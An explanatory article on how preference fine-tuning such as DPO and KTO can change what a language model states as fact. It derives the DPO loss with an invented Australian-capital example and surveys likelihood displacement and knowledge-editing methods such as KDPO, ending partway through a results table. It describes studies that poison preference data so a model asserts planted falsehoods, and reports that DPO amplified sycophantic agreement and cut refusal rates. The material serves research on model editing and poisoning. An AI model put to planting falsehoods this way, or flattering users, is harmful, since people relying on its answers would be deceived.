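# Editing what a language model states as fact through preference fine-tuning

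## What preference fine-tuning is and what counts as a model's belief

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers mostly use the method to make assistants more helpful, more polite and safer. The procedure does not check whether answers are true, so if the false answer in a pair is labelled chosen, training pushes the model towards the falsehood. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and for some years the common expectation was that it would be small.

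### How a language model comes by its answers

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a language model in the strict sense as a function from text to probabilities. The function takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Given a question about the capital of France, the model assigns a high probability to "Paris", a low one to "Marseille" and a tiny one to every other string of words, and the surrounding software samples an answer. The model does not keep "Paris" in a slot marked "capital of France", so changing what it states as fact means moving probability from one answer to another.

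Most of those probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and code for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, much of it from web crawls and scientific PDFs. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) note that a base model given a question may repeat it or add new ones.

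Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers supply prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers, with no rejected answer for contrast. Preference training follows. Olmo 3 and similar recipes then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or another model can score.

Preference training is much smaller in scale than pretraining or SFT. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, SFT used more than two million examples, while the preference dataset holds 200,000 pairs. For the model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model), pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days of training, and all the later stages together took about nine. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, ran the later stages on a smaller Olmo 3 model and set the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, eighty times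 lower for preference training than for SFT.

### Where preference labels come from

Paid annotators are the classic source of preference data. In the method Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers sample two answers to each prompt from the SFT model, and people mark the one they prefer. Ordinary users are another source. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Hypnosis* that providers collect ratings from everyday use and periodically update their models on them. A thumbs-up usually applies to a single answer, not a comparison between two. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), trains directly on single answers marked good or bad.

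Sometimes no person compares the answers. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, on the assumption that the larger model would do better overall. They filtered the chosen answers by topic and for traces of other models' identities, but deliberately left the rejected ones unfiltered because wrong answers may supply useful contrast. The chat version of Olmo 3 also uses a judge model, which is a language model that grades answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the chat version's training data combine 125,000 pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, 125,000 pairs from the output of 23 open models that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

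These labels record which answer a person liked, which one a judge model scored higher, or which one came from the bigger model. The chosen answer may still be false, and people can like an answer for reasons other than its truth. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings.

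Developers once needed a complex pipeline to use such labels. The engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the one that Ouyang and colleagues built for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the PPO stage used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

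In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could do preference training without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the preference pairs and measures changes against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. On models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. This simpler method also made preference training practical for anyone with an open model and a file of pairs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one kind of preference fine-tuning and calls DPO and its descendants "direct alignment algorithms".

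### What "belief" means for a language model

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) defines a model's belief as its relative preference between a true and a false answer to the same question. This makes it possible to measure whether training changed a belief, by comparing the probabilities the model gives the two answers before and after. For "What animal runs the fastest?", the paper's dataset pairs "cheetah" with "tiger". Belief defined this way is a matter of degree, and the two answers have the same format as a preference pair. However, the measure ignores all other answers, so a model can favour the false answer over the true one while giving most of its probability to a third.

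Churina and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on text that asserted false answers, without using preference pairs. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to two alternative answers, and also let the models write freely. Typically 25 to 35 per cent of the written answers matched neither alternative, which the probability comparison could not show. That share changed little as the proportion of false text rose.

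Researchers measure a model's beliefs in several ways, and the results can disagree. In a forced choice, the model receives two answers and picks one. With an open question, it writes its own answer, which a person or a judge model then classifies. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, instead of its output. They usually do this with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, build theirs from plain statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They take the difference between the average activations for true statements and the average for false ones. This difference is a direction inside the network, and a new statement's position along it indicates whether the model represents the statement as true.

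Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the output and activations of Llama 3.3 70B did not always match. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asserted a falsehood, the model used it in later tasks, but its activations still distinguished the claim from genuine knowledge, and the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. A model's answers to two open-ended questions can also conflict. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents that assumed an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text containing it. Neither experiment used preference pairs. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge.

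Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "belief". Shanahan's earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argued that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, strictly speaking, have beliefs, because it generates likely continuations of text, has no intention to communicate, and does not inhabit the world its sentences describe. Shanahan has since tied belief to behaviour, so the answer may differ for the larger systems that developers build around a model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, focus on the network's internal representations and propose four criteria for calling one belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe that sorts true statements from false ones on a test set provides evidence mainly about accuracy.

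Interpretationists instead hold that a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the predictive part. They put 16 prompts to each of nine models about cases of kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the outcomes of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether one hidden number per case could predict the responses. For highly capable models it ranked them correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, and for weaker models it did much worse. This is a decent argument for using the word "belief" about strong models, but a weaker one for using it about the models of seven billion parameters or fewer in which Churina and colleagues, and Hillel and colleagues,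 planted falsehoods.

### Knowledge editing

Developers wanted to change particular facts in trained models before DPO existed. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and developers don't want to retrain from scratch every time a government changes or companies merge. Knowledge editing means changing such facts individually. A good edit also leaves unrelated knowledge as it was, a property called locality.

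Slocum and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Prompting gives the model the new information each time it is used and changes no weights. Mechanistic editing locates the parts of the network tied to a fact and changes only those, for example so that the model gives the best temperature for baking a cake as 450°F instead of 350°F. Fine-tuning trains the model on paraphrases of the claim or on many documents that assume it, and may change any weight.

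*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies DPO, a preference training method, to updating a model's knowledge. It reports that in about two thirds of the preference pairs, the answer meant to serve as the bad example already agreed with the correct one on the facts, so the model could learn only a difference in wording from those pairs.

### The case that preference training changes only style

If that happens in a dataset built to teach facts, ordinary preference data is unlikely to teach many. Researchers who examined ordinary models concluded that training after pretraining mostly changes how a model responds. *LIMA* (2023) named this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. *LIMA* supported the hypothesis indirectly, by showing that SFT on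 only 1,000 examples could produce a good assistant.

Lin and colleagues took answers from tuned models, such as a Llama 2 chat model that had gone through SFT and RLHF, and checked how the base model ranked each token at the same position. For the Llama 2 model, 77.7 per cent of tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens had clearly shifted, and these were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Words that carried knowledge were largely unchanged.

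Other measurements also show little change after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score of 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after. Du and colleagues mapped where in Llama 3.1 8B a fact influences the output, and the maps for the base model and the fully tuned one correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction their probe used to distinguish true statements from false ones also changed little.

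All of this evidence comes from models trained on the usual data, which nobody had designed to misinform them, so it doesn't show what the method can do with other data. The token counts are also limited reassurance, because changing one token can be enough to make a statement false (450 instead of 350). And an average can stay stable while individual scores change. With RLHF, GPT-4's score on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7 to 63.3 per cent, while its SAT maths score fell from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent.

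Three papers also criticise the hypothesis itself. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that it lacks precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", so supporters and critics can mean different things by them. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that gains in style and format level off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, whereas reasoning keeps improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that a base model given only the superficial part of alignment still did worse than the fully aligned model on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

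Ettinger and colleagues now treat preference training as a way to improve a model's abilities in its own right. Further SFT on answers from the larger Qwen model made Olmo 3 worse, but training it to prefer those answers over much weaker ones made it better. In the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (74.9 per cent before, 74.8 after), but raised the score on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 20.8 to 24.7. New knowledge and better access to facts already stored would explain that rise equally well.

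Training a model's tone can also change what it states as fact. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which five models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors and became more likely to affirm false beliefs. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments with human and simulated users, found that preference fine-tuning lengthened answers and amplified the traits that raters reward, including sycophancy. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO.

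The original DPO paper describes preference training as selecting from the wide range of behaviour a model learned in pretraining, which is a better description than "style". Rafailov and colleagues want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, without asserting it in half of its answers. But if the model knows about the misconception, preference training could also select the false answer.

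Hillel and colleagues inserted false claims into one in ten examples of a 2,000-example preference dataset and trained the model Zephyr-7B-beta on it. They used KTO for their main runs and checked the attack separately with DPO. When the claims were about invented entities, such as an animal called a "wag", the trained model picked the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of forced choices and produced it in answer to 93 per cent of open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely moved, from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Preference fine-tuning can therefore change what a model claims as well as its tone. Invented entities are an easy case, though, because pretraining had given the model no true answer for the training to displace. When a model already answers a question correctly, it assigns most of the probability to the true answer, and DPO has to shift that probability away.

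## How direct preference optimisation moves a model from a true answer to a false one

Suppose a developer wants a model to say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. When asked for the capital, the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.05, and all other answers a combined 0.05. The developer creates a preference pair with Sydney as the chosen answer and Canberra as the rejected one. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each city counts as a single token.

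### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. A reward r(x, y) scores answer y to prompt x, and the aim is to find the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the new model, and it is zero only when the two models agree. β sets the price of moving away.

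Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average gives r − β log(π/π_ref), which equals −β log(π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))). Dividing π_ref × exp(r/β) by its sum over all possible answers, Z(x), turns it into a proper probability distribution. The objective is then β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and that distribution. Z(x) does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when π matches the distribution exactly:

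π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. An answer that starts at zero probability stays at zero. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of only 0.289 multiplies Sydney's odds against Canberra by 18, which makes the two equally likely.

The difficulty is Z(x), a sum over every string the model could write, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it in two steps. First they rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the model:

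r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

They then assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options. It puts the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is β times the margin:

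margin = log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected))

The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability that this formula gives to the recorded label, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so for every pair the margin is zero and the loss is −log(1/2) = 0.693, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the two answers.

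### What the gradient contains

Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair the gradient is

−β × σ(−β × margin) × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

The last bracket gives the direction of the training step, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front sets the size of the step. It is large when the model's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, and it shrinks as the margin in favour of the chosen answer grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

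The formula uses the prompt, two strings, the probabilities that two models give those strings, and a label, none of which records whether an answer is true. If the developer had marked Canberra as chosen instead, the gradient at the first step would have had the same size and the opposite direction. The model's initial confidence in Canberra doesn't change the weighting, because σ(0) is one half for every pair. Whether an answer is true can affect training only through the labels or through what the reference model already learned.

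### How far training has to go

For Sydney to become as likely as Canberra, training must raise the odds of Sydney against Canberra from 1:18 to 1:1, which requires a margin of ln 18 = 2.89. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the loss at which the two answers in any pair become equally likely. For this pair, the loss is 0.559 at β = 0.1 and 0.212 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation.

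At β = 0.1, most of the initial loss remains when the two cities are equally likely, and training continues to shift the model towards Sydney. The weighting factor falls to half its starting value only when Sydney is about 3,280 times as likely as Canberra. At β = 0.5, it halves when Canberra is still twice as likely as Sydney. A higher β makes the weighting factor fall sooner, but it never reaches zero.

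β can fix a finite stopping point only if the labels disagree. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. In the Australian case, 57 per cent of raters would have to prefer Sydney to make the cities equally likely at β = 0.1, and 81 per cent at β = 0.5. If everyone prefers Sydney, the ideal odds are infinite at any β. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing true unanimity with a dataset that happens to record one rater's opinion, but the standard loss treats a lone label in the same way. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps determine where training ends. IPO, a variant of DPO, instead aims for a finite margin.

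Chen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that DPO might fail to flip an answer. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and tracked the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of these pairs. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

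Reward accuracy, the common measure of progress in DPO training, can be high while the true answers are still more likely than the false ones, because it counts a pair as correct once its margin is above zero. With a margin of 1, the Sydney pair would count as correct even though Canberra would still be 6.6 times as likely as Sydney.

This result gives reason to doubt that a single pair in a large, ordinary dataset will change a fact, but it is weaker evidence about a deliberate edit. The hardest pairs to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones and tended to have more ambiguous labels, whereas "Sydney" against "Canberra" is short and has a clear label. Someone planting a falsehood can also keep training past the point where the held-out loss is lowest.

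The required margin also depends on the falsehood's starting probability. If the developer had chosen "Reykjavik", and the reference model gave it a probability of one in a million, the margin would have to reach 13.7 to make it as likely as the true answer. At β = 0.5, the loss on that pair would have to fall to about 0.001.

### When both answers lose probability

Training can make Sydney more likely than Canberra without making the model likely to say Sydney. Suppose that after training Canberra has a probability of 0.02 and Sydney 0.04. The margin is 3.58 and the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.530, lower than when the two answers are equally likely. But other answers now have 94 per cent of the probability, and Sydney is less likely than before training.

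A model that gave Sydney 0.60 and Canberra 0.30 would have the same margin and loss. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, because Z(x), the term that linked them to every other answer, has cancelled out.

DPO would produce the good outcome if the model were a simple table with a separate score for each answer. Each step would raise Sydney's score, lower Canberra's by the same amount and leave the others alone. At a margin of 3.58, the probabilities would be 0.60 for Sydney, 0.30 for Canberra and 0.10 for the rest. A real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so changing the scores of two answers also changes the scores of others.

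In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability during successful preference training. Each run used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers such as "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Never". They trained three models of up to eight billion parameters with DPO, after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen words. The chosen word's probability fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96.

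The preferred answer lost probability to different answers depending on the pair. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues call this benign. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. They call this catastrophic because the answers that gained probability meant the opposite of the preferred one.

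Their explanation begins with the output vector that a model stores for each token. The model scores a token by comparing this vector with the network's internal state, so the easiest way to favour Sydney over Canberra is to move that state along the difference between their vectors. Any other token whose vector points in the direction of that difference also gains probability. The chosen token tends to lose more probability when its vector is more similar to the rejected token's. Melbourne might gain from this pair because it shares much of what distinguishes Sydney from Canberra, such as being a large coastal city. This example is speculative, since the single-token tests used words of agreement and refusal rather than competing facts.

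For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES from the network's internal states as it processes each answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed states, minus the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. They then grouped answer pairs by score, 512 to a group, and trained models on the separate groups. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict these changes.

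*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an analysis that conflicts with this, concluding that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen answer's likelihood. The analysis uses the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the reference model. This average cannot be positive because it equals minus a KL divergence. But an average over typical answers is weak evidence about one planted answer that the reference model rarely gives, and the low-scoring pairs show that a chosen answer's likelihood can rise.

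Other researchers emphasise how DPO pushes down the rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland identified a "squeezing effect", in which this push also lowers the probability of nearly all other answers and moves it to whichever answer, apart from the rejected one, was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable. On this account, a falsehood is easier to train in if it is already the model's second choice, because probability leaving Canberra would move to Sydney anyway. A developer who marked Perth as chosen might also end up with Sydney. The risk of squeezing would grow during training, as Canberra became improbable and DPO continued to push it down.

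*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the directions where the loss has the highest curvature. Along these directions, updates against the rejected answer quickly amplify errors. The paper proposes an optimisation method that penalises this curvature.

Displacement also persists. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen summaries whose probability had fallen after one pass through the training data. With DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 99.99 per cent of them became even less probable in the second pass, compared with 10.91 per cent under SquaredPO, the paper's alternative loss. In a vision-language model, *ACPO* (2026) measured a final margin of about 27 between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers' reward rose early,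 then went through a long decline to only +2, while the rejected answers' reward ended at −25, so almost all of the margin came from pushing the rejected answers down.

Displacement matters more when fewer answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues think it is often harmless in general instruction-following, where a reply can take many forms. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on maths and reasoning, and notes that such questions have few correct responses. The same problem arises when planting a fact, because the edit fails if the model says Melbourne instead of the planted answer. But displacement is enough if the goal is only to stop the model saying Canberra.

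### The same edit with SFT and KTO

SFT on the answer "Sydney" uses a simpler loss, −log π(Sydney), with no rejected answer and no reference model. In the table-like model, the first SFT step would raise Sydney's score by 0.95 units, lower Canberra's by 0.90 and lower all the others by 0.05 in total. Canberra falls even though it does not appear in the training data, because probabilities must add up to one. DPO changes the scores by +1 for Sydney, −1 for Canberra and zero for the rest, ignoring the common weighting factor.

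Hillel and colleagues write the KTO loss for a single rated answer as

1 − σ(±β × (log(π/π_ref) − z))

with a plus sign for a good answer and a minus sign for a bad one. Here z is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model on that prompt. A good answer must therefore gain more than the model has moved overall before its loss drops below the starting value of 0.5. KTO's push is also strongest near that point and weakens on both sides, while DPO's stays strong for pairs that are badly out of order.

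The table below gives each loss for the two outcomes that have the same DPO loss. It uses β = 0.1 and assumes that the other answers keep their relative proportions.

| Training method | Before training | Sydney 0.60, Canberra 0.30 | Sydney 0.04, Canberra 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| SFT on Sydney | 3.00 | 0.51 | 3.22 |
| KTO, Sydney marked good | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.572 |
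| KTO, Sydney good and Canberra bad (mean) | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.458 |

SFT penalises the failed edit heavily, and KTO penalises it more mildly if the only feedback is a thumbs-up for Sydney. If the data also contain a thumbs-down for Canberra, KTO penalises the failed edit barely more than a successful one, because suppressing Canberra can reduce the loss almost as much as promoting Sydney.

SFT also has a weakness, because its training data doesn't show which of two answers is better. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen answers alone, the models became little better at ranking those answers above the rejected ones. This may not matter much for a one-word fact, since raising the probability of "Sydney" far enough must lower the probability of "Canberra".

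Developers can add an SFT term to the DPO loss, which raises the loss when the chosen answer becomes less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that it largely suppressed the fall in the chosen answers' likelihood, although the study did not test whether this displacement would have appeared without it.

Razin and colleagues compared the two remedies in an experiment on safety training. They trained models to refuse unsafe requests, but in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were already refusals. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, although it was meant only to teach refusal. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, worked better and raised refusals further. A developer trying to plant a fact could presumably use the same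 remedies.

### Does DPO change what the model knows?

If DPO succeeds and the model says Australia's capital is Sydney, the network may still store the fact that it is Canberra. *Style-Debiased DPO* argues that it usually does, because a preference stage mostly changes how a model accesses knowledge and leaves the stored knowledge roughly intact. The paper divides the chance of a correct answer into two factors, the chance that the network stores the fact and the chance that it outputs the fact if stored.

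The argument starts from a limit on how far the ideal model can move. The ideal model maximises reward minus the KL penalty, so it must score at least as well as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. The penalty therefore can't exceed the reward gained:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (reward gained)/β

A higher β means a tighter limit for a given gain in reward, but the limit still allows a large change to one fact. Suppose Sydney has a reward of 0.289, every other answer has a reward of zero, and β = 0.1. The ideal model then gives Sydney and Canberra a probability of 0.49 each, which is an almost tenfold rise for Sydney. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.79, well below the limit of 1.26.

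The paper's argument from this limit to a claim about stored knowledge requires three further conditions. The first is that rewards are bounded. Unanimous labels violate this condition because they make the ideal odds infinite, and a developer planting a falsehood would normally label every pair the same way.

The second condition is that the trained model stays near the ideal one. Training can overshoot, as happened in the paper's runs with ordinary DPO. The starting model scored 56.2 per cent on questions about a set of articles it had been trained on. With a learning rate of one millionth, it ended training at 47.0 per cent, while with a quarter of that rate it ended at 56.3. Some of the fall at the higher rate came from answers in an unusable format, so lost knowledge doesn't account for all of it.

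The third condition is the paper's assumption that what a model stores depends on its weights only through the answers it gives, and that a small change in those answers implies only a small change in storage. The share of stored facts can then change by at most a constant times √(KL/2). Nobody has measured the constant. If it were 1, and the answers to every question shifted as much as those to the Australian one, the share could change by up to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumption also rules out by definition a case that matters here, in which two models give the same answers but store different things.

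The mathematics therefore provides little protection for any particular fact. The empirical evidence for the access account is better. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 0.063 during continued pretraining on the new articles, but by only 0.008 in the following preference stage, which used the paper's modified DPO. However, half of the data in that stage was general preference pairs added to prevent forgetting, and the paper calls the result corroboration rather than proof. General benchmarks also don't measure whether the network still represents Canberra as the capital after it has been trained to say Sydney.

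## What a preference pair has to contain to change a fact

A preference label applies to a whole answer and doesn't show which words made it the preferred one. If the chosen answer is "Sydney." and the rejected one is a friendly paragraph about Canberra, the pair teaches the model to prefer Sydney to Canberra, short answers to long ones, and blunt answers to friendly ones. How well DPO changes a fact therefore depends on what else differs between the two answers.

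### Length, wording and other unintended lessons

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a simplified model where an answer's log-probability is, apart from normalisation, a weighted sum of its features. The features might include whether the answer names Sydney and how many words it has. At the first training step, the push on each weight equals β/2 times the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. The model therefore starts to learn any feature whose average differs, whether or not it relates to the facts.

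Suppose that in every pair, only the chosen answer states the planted claim. The chosen answer is also shorter than the rejected one in 90 per cent of pairs, and longer by the same amount in the other 10 per cent. If each difference counts as one unit, the average difference is 1 for the claim and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for brevity, so the first training step pushes the model towards short answers 80 per cent as hard as towards the claim. Longer training can correct this, because only the claim predicts the label in every pair. But if the chosen answer is always shorter, brevity predicts the labels as well as the claim does.

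Real answers are messier than this example. Moya and colleagues prove that, as long as margins stay small, DPO generally ends up putting some weight on an irrelevant feature if the feature's average differs between chosen and rejected answers, or if the feature is correlated with relevant ones. More data of the same kind doesn't help. When they reversed the correlation in tests, a small neural network scored about 25 per cent whether they had trained it on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

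They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with a hotel's quality. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on similar data but only 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed, according to the team's summary for a general audience, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*.

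Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features and have random labels. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(β × margin) + log σ(−β × margin)]

The loss on a tie is lowest when the margin is zero, so training on ties reduces any preference the model has learned for one style over the other. In the hotel experiment, adding 30 per cent ties with large irrelevant differences raised accuracy on the reversed data from 64 to 87 per cent. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie pushes the margin towards zero with a strength proportional to |tanh(β × margin/2)|. A tie therefore has no effect if the model is indifferent between the two answers, and the most effect if it strongly prefers one. For the Australian example, a useful tie would contain two answers that both name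 Sydney, one in three words and the other in thirty.

### KDPO and the model's current answer

*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) describes an early DPO-based editing method called knowledge direct preference optimisation, or KDPO. It generates the rejected answer using the chosen one, which removes many unintended differences between the two.

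Rozner and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Lionel Messi was born in the city of", with "Milan, Italy" as the new answer. The unedited model completes it with "Rosario, Argentina". If ordinary DPO used that completion as the rejected answer, it would make "Rosario" less likely after the prompt and "Argentina" less likely after "Rosario". The researchers worry that the second change could also damage the model's knowledge that Rosario is in Argentina.

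KDPO instead uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the rejected answer from the prompt plus the preceding part of the new answer. The model's first prediction is still "Rosario". For the next one, it is given Milan as Messi's birthplace, so it predicts "Italy". The rejected answer becomes "Rosario, Italy".

KDPO also scores both answers in the context of the new one. "Italy" follows "Milan" in both calculations, so its probability is the same in each and the two terms cancel in the loss. Only the contrast between "Milan" and "Rosario" is left to train on. In ordinary DPO, shared words cancel only up to the first difference between the answers, because later words follow different text.

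Each edit runs for up to ten cycles of eight training steps. At the start of each cycle, the current model generates a new answer. If it matches the target, the edit ends; otherwise it becomes the rejected answer for that cycle. The average edit took four cycles and 29 steps. Regenerating the answer should also help with likelihood displacement. If training on the Australian pair moved probability from Canberra to Melbourne, Melbourne would become the rejected answer in the next cycle, whereas training on a fixed pair would keep lowering the probability of Canberra.

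KDPO intervenes more forcefully than ordinary preference training. It changes only one layer of the network, but its learning rate is 100 times the one in the original DPO paper. The published algorithm also makes a new reference copy of the model for each edit, so over a long series of edits the reference doesn't keep the model close to its original state.

### What KDPO achieved

Rozner and colleagues made 100 or 500 edits in sequence and tested the model after the last one. Edit success measures whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question and to paraphrases of it. Portability measures whether the edit carries over to related questions, such as those that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or require another reasoning step. Locality measures whether unrelated knowledge stays the same. They also measured fluency, which falls when a model repeats itself.

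Of the four datasets, WikiData counterfact is the closest to planting falsehoods, since it replaces facts about popular subjects with made-up ones. After 100 of these edits to Llama 3 8B, KDPO had an edit success of 86.7 per cent, compared with 87.4 for the best baseline, SFT on a single layer. But KDPO's locality, the share of unrelated knowledge in the test left unchanged, was 42.5 per cent, compared with 2.7 for the baseline. The difference in locality was much smaller on Qwen1.5-7B, where KDPO scored 53.9 and the same baseline 48.3.

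Rozner and colleagues also compared KDPO with ordinary DPO. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama 2 7B on the same dataset. The last column averages three general benchmarks, on which the unedited model scored 62.8.

| Method | Edit success, 100 / 500 edits | Portability, 100 / 500 edits | Locality, 100 / 500 edits | General benchmarks, 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on one layer | 92.5 / 93.5 | 48.4 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 18.1 | 54.0 |
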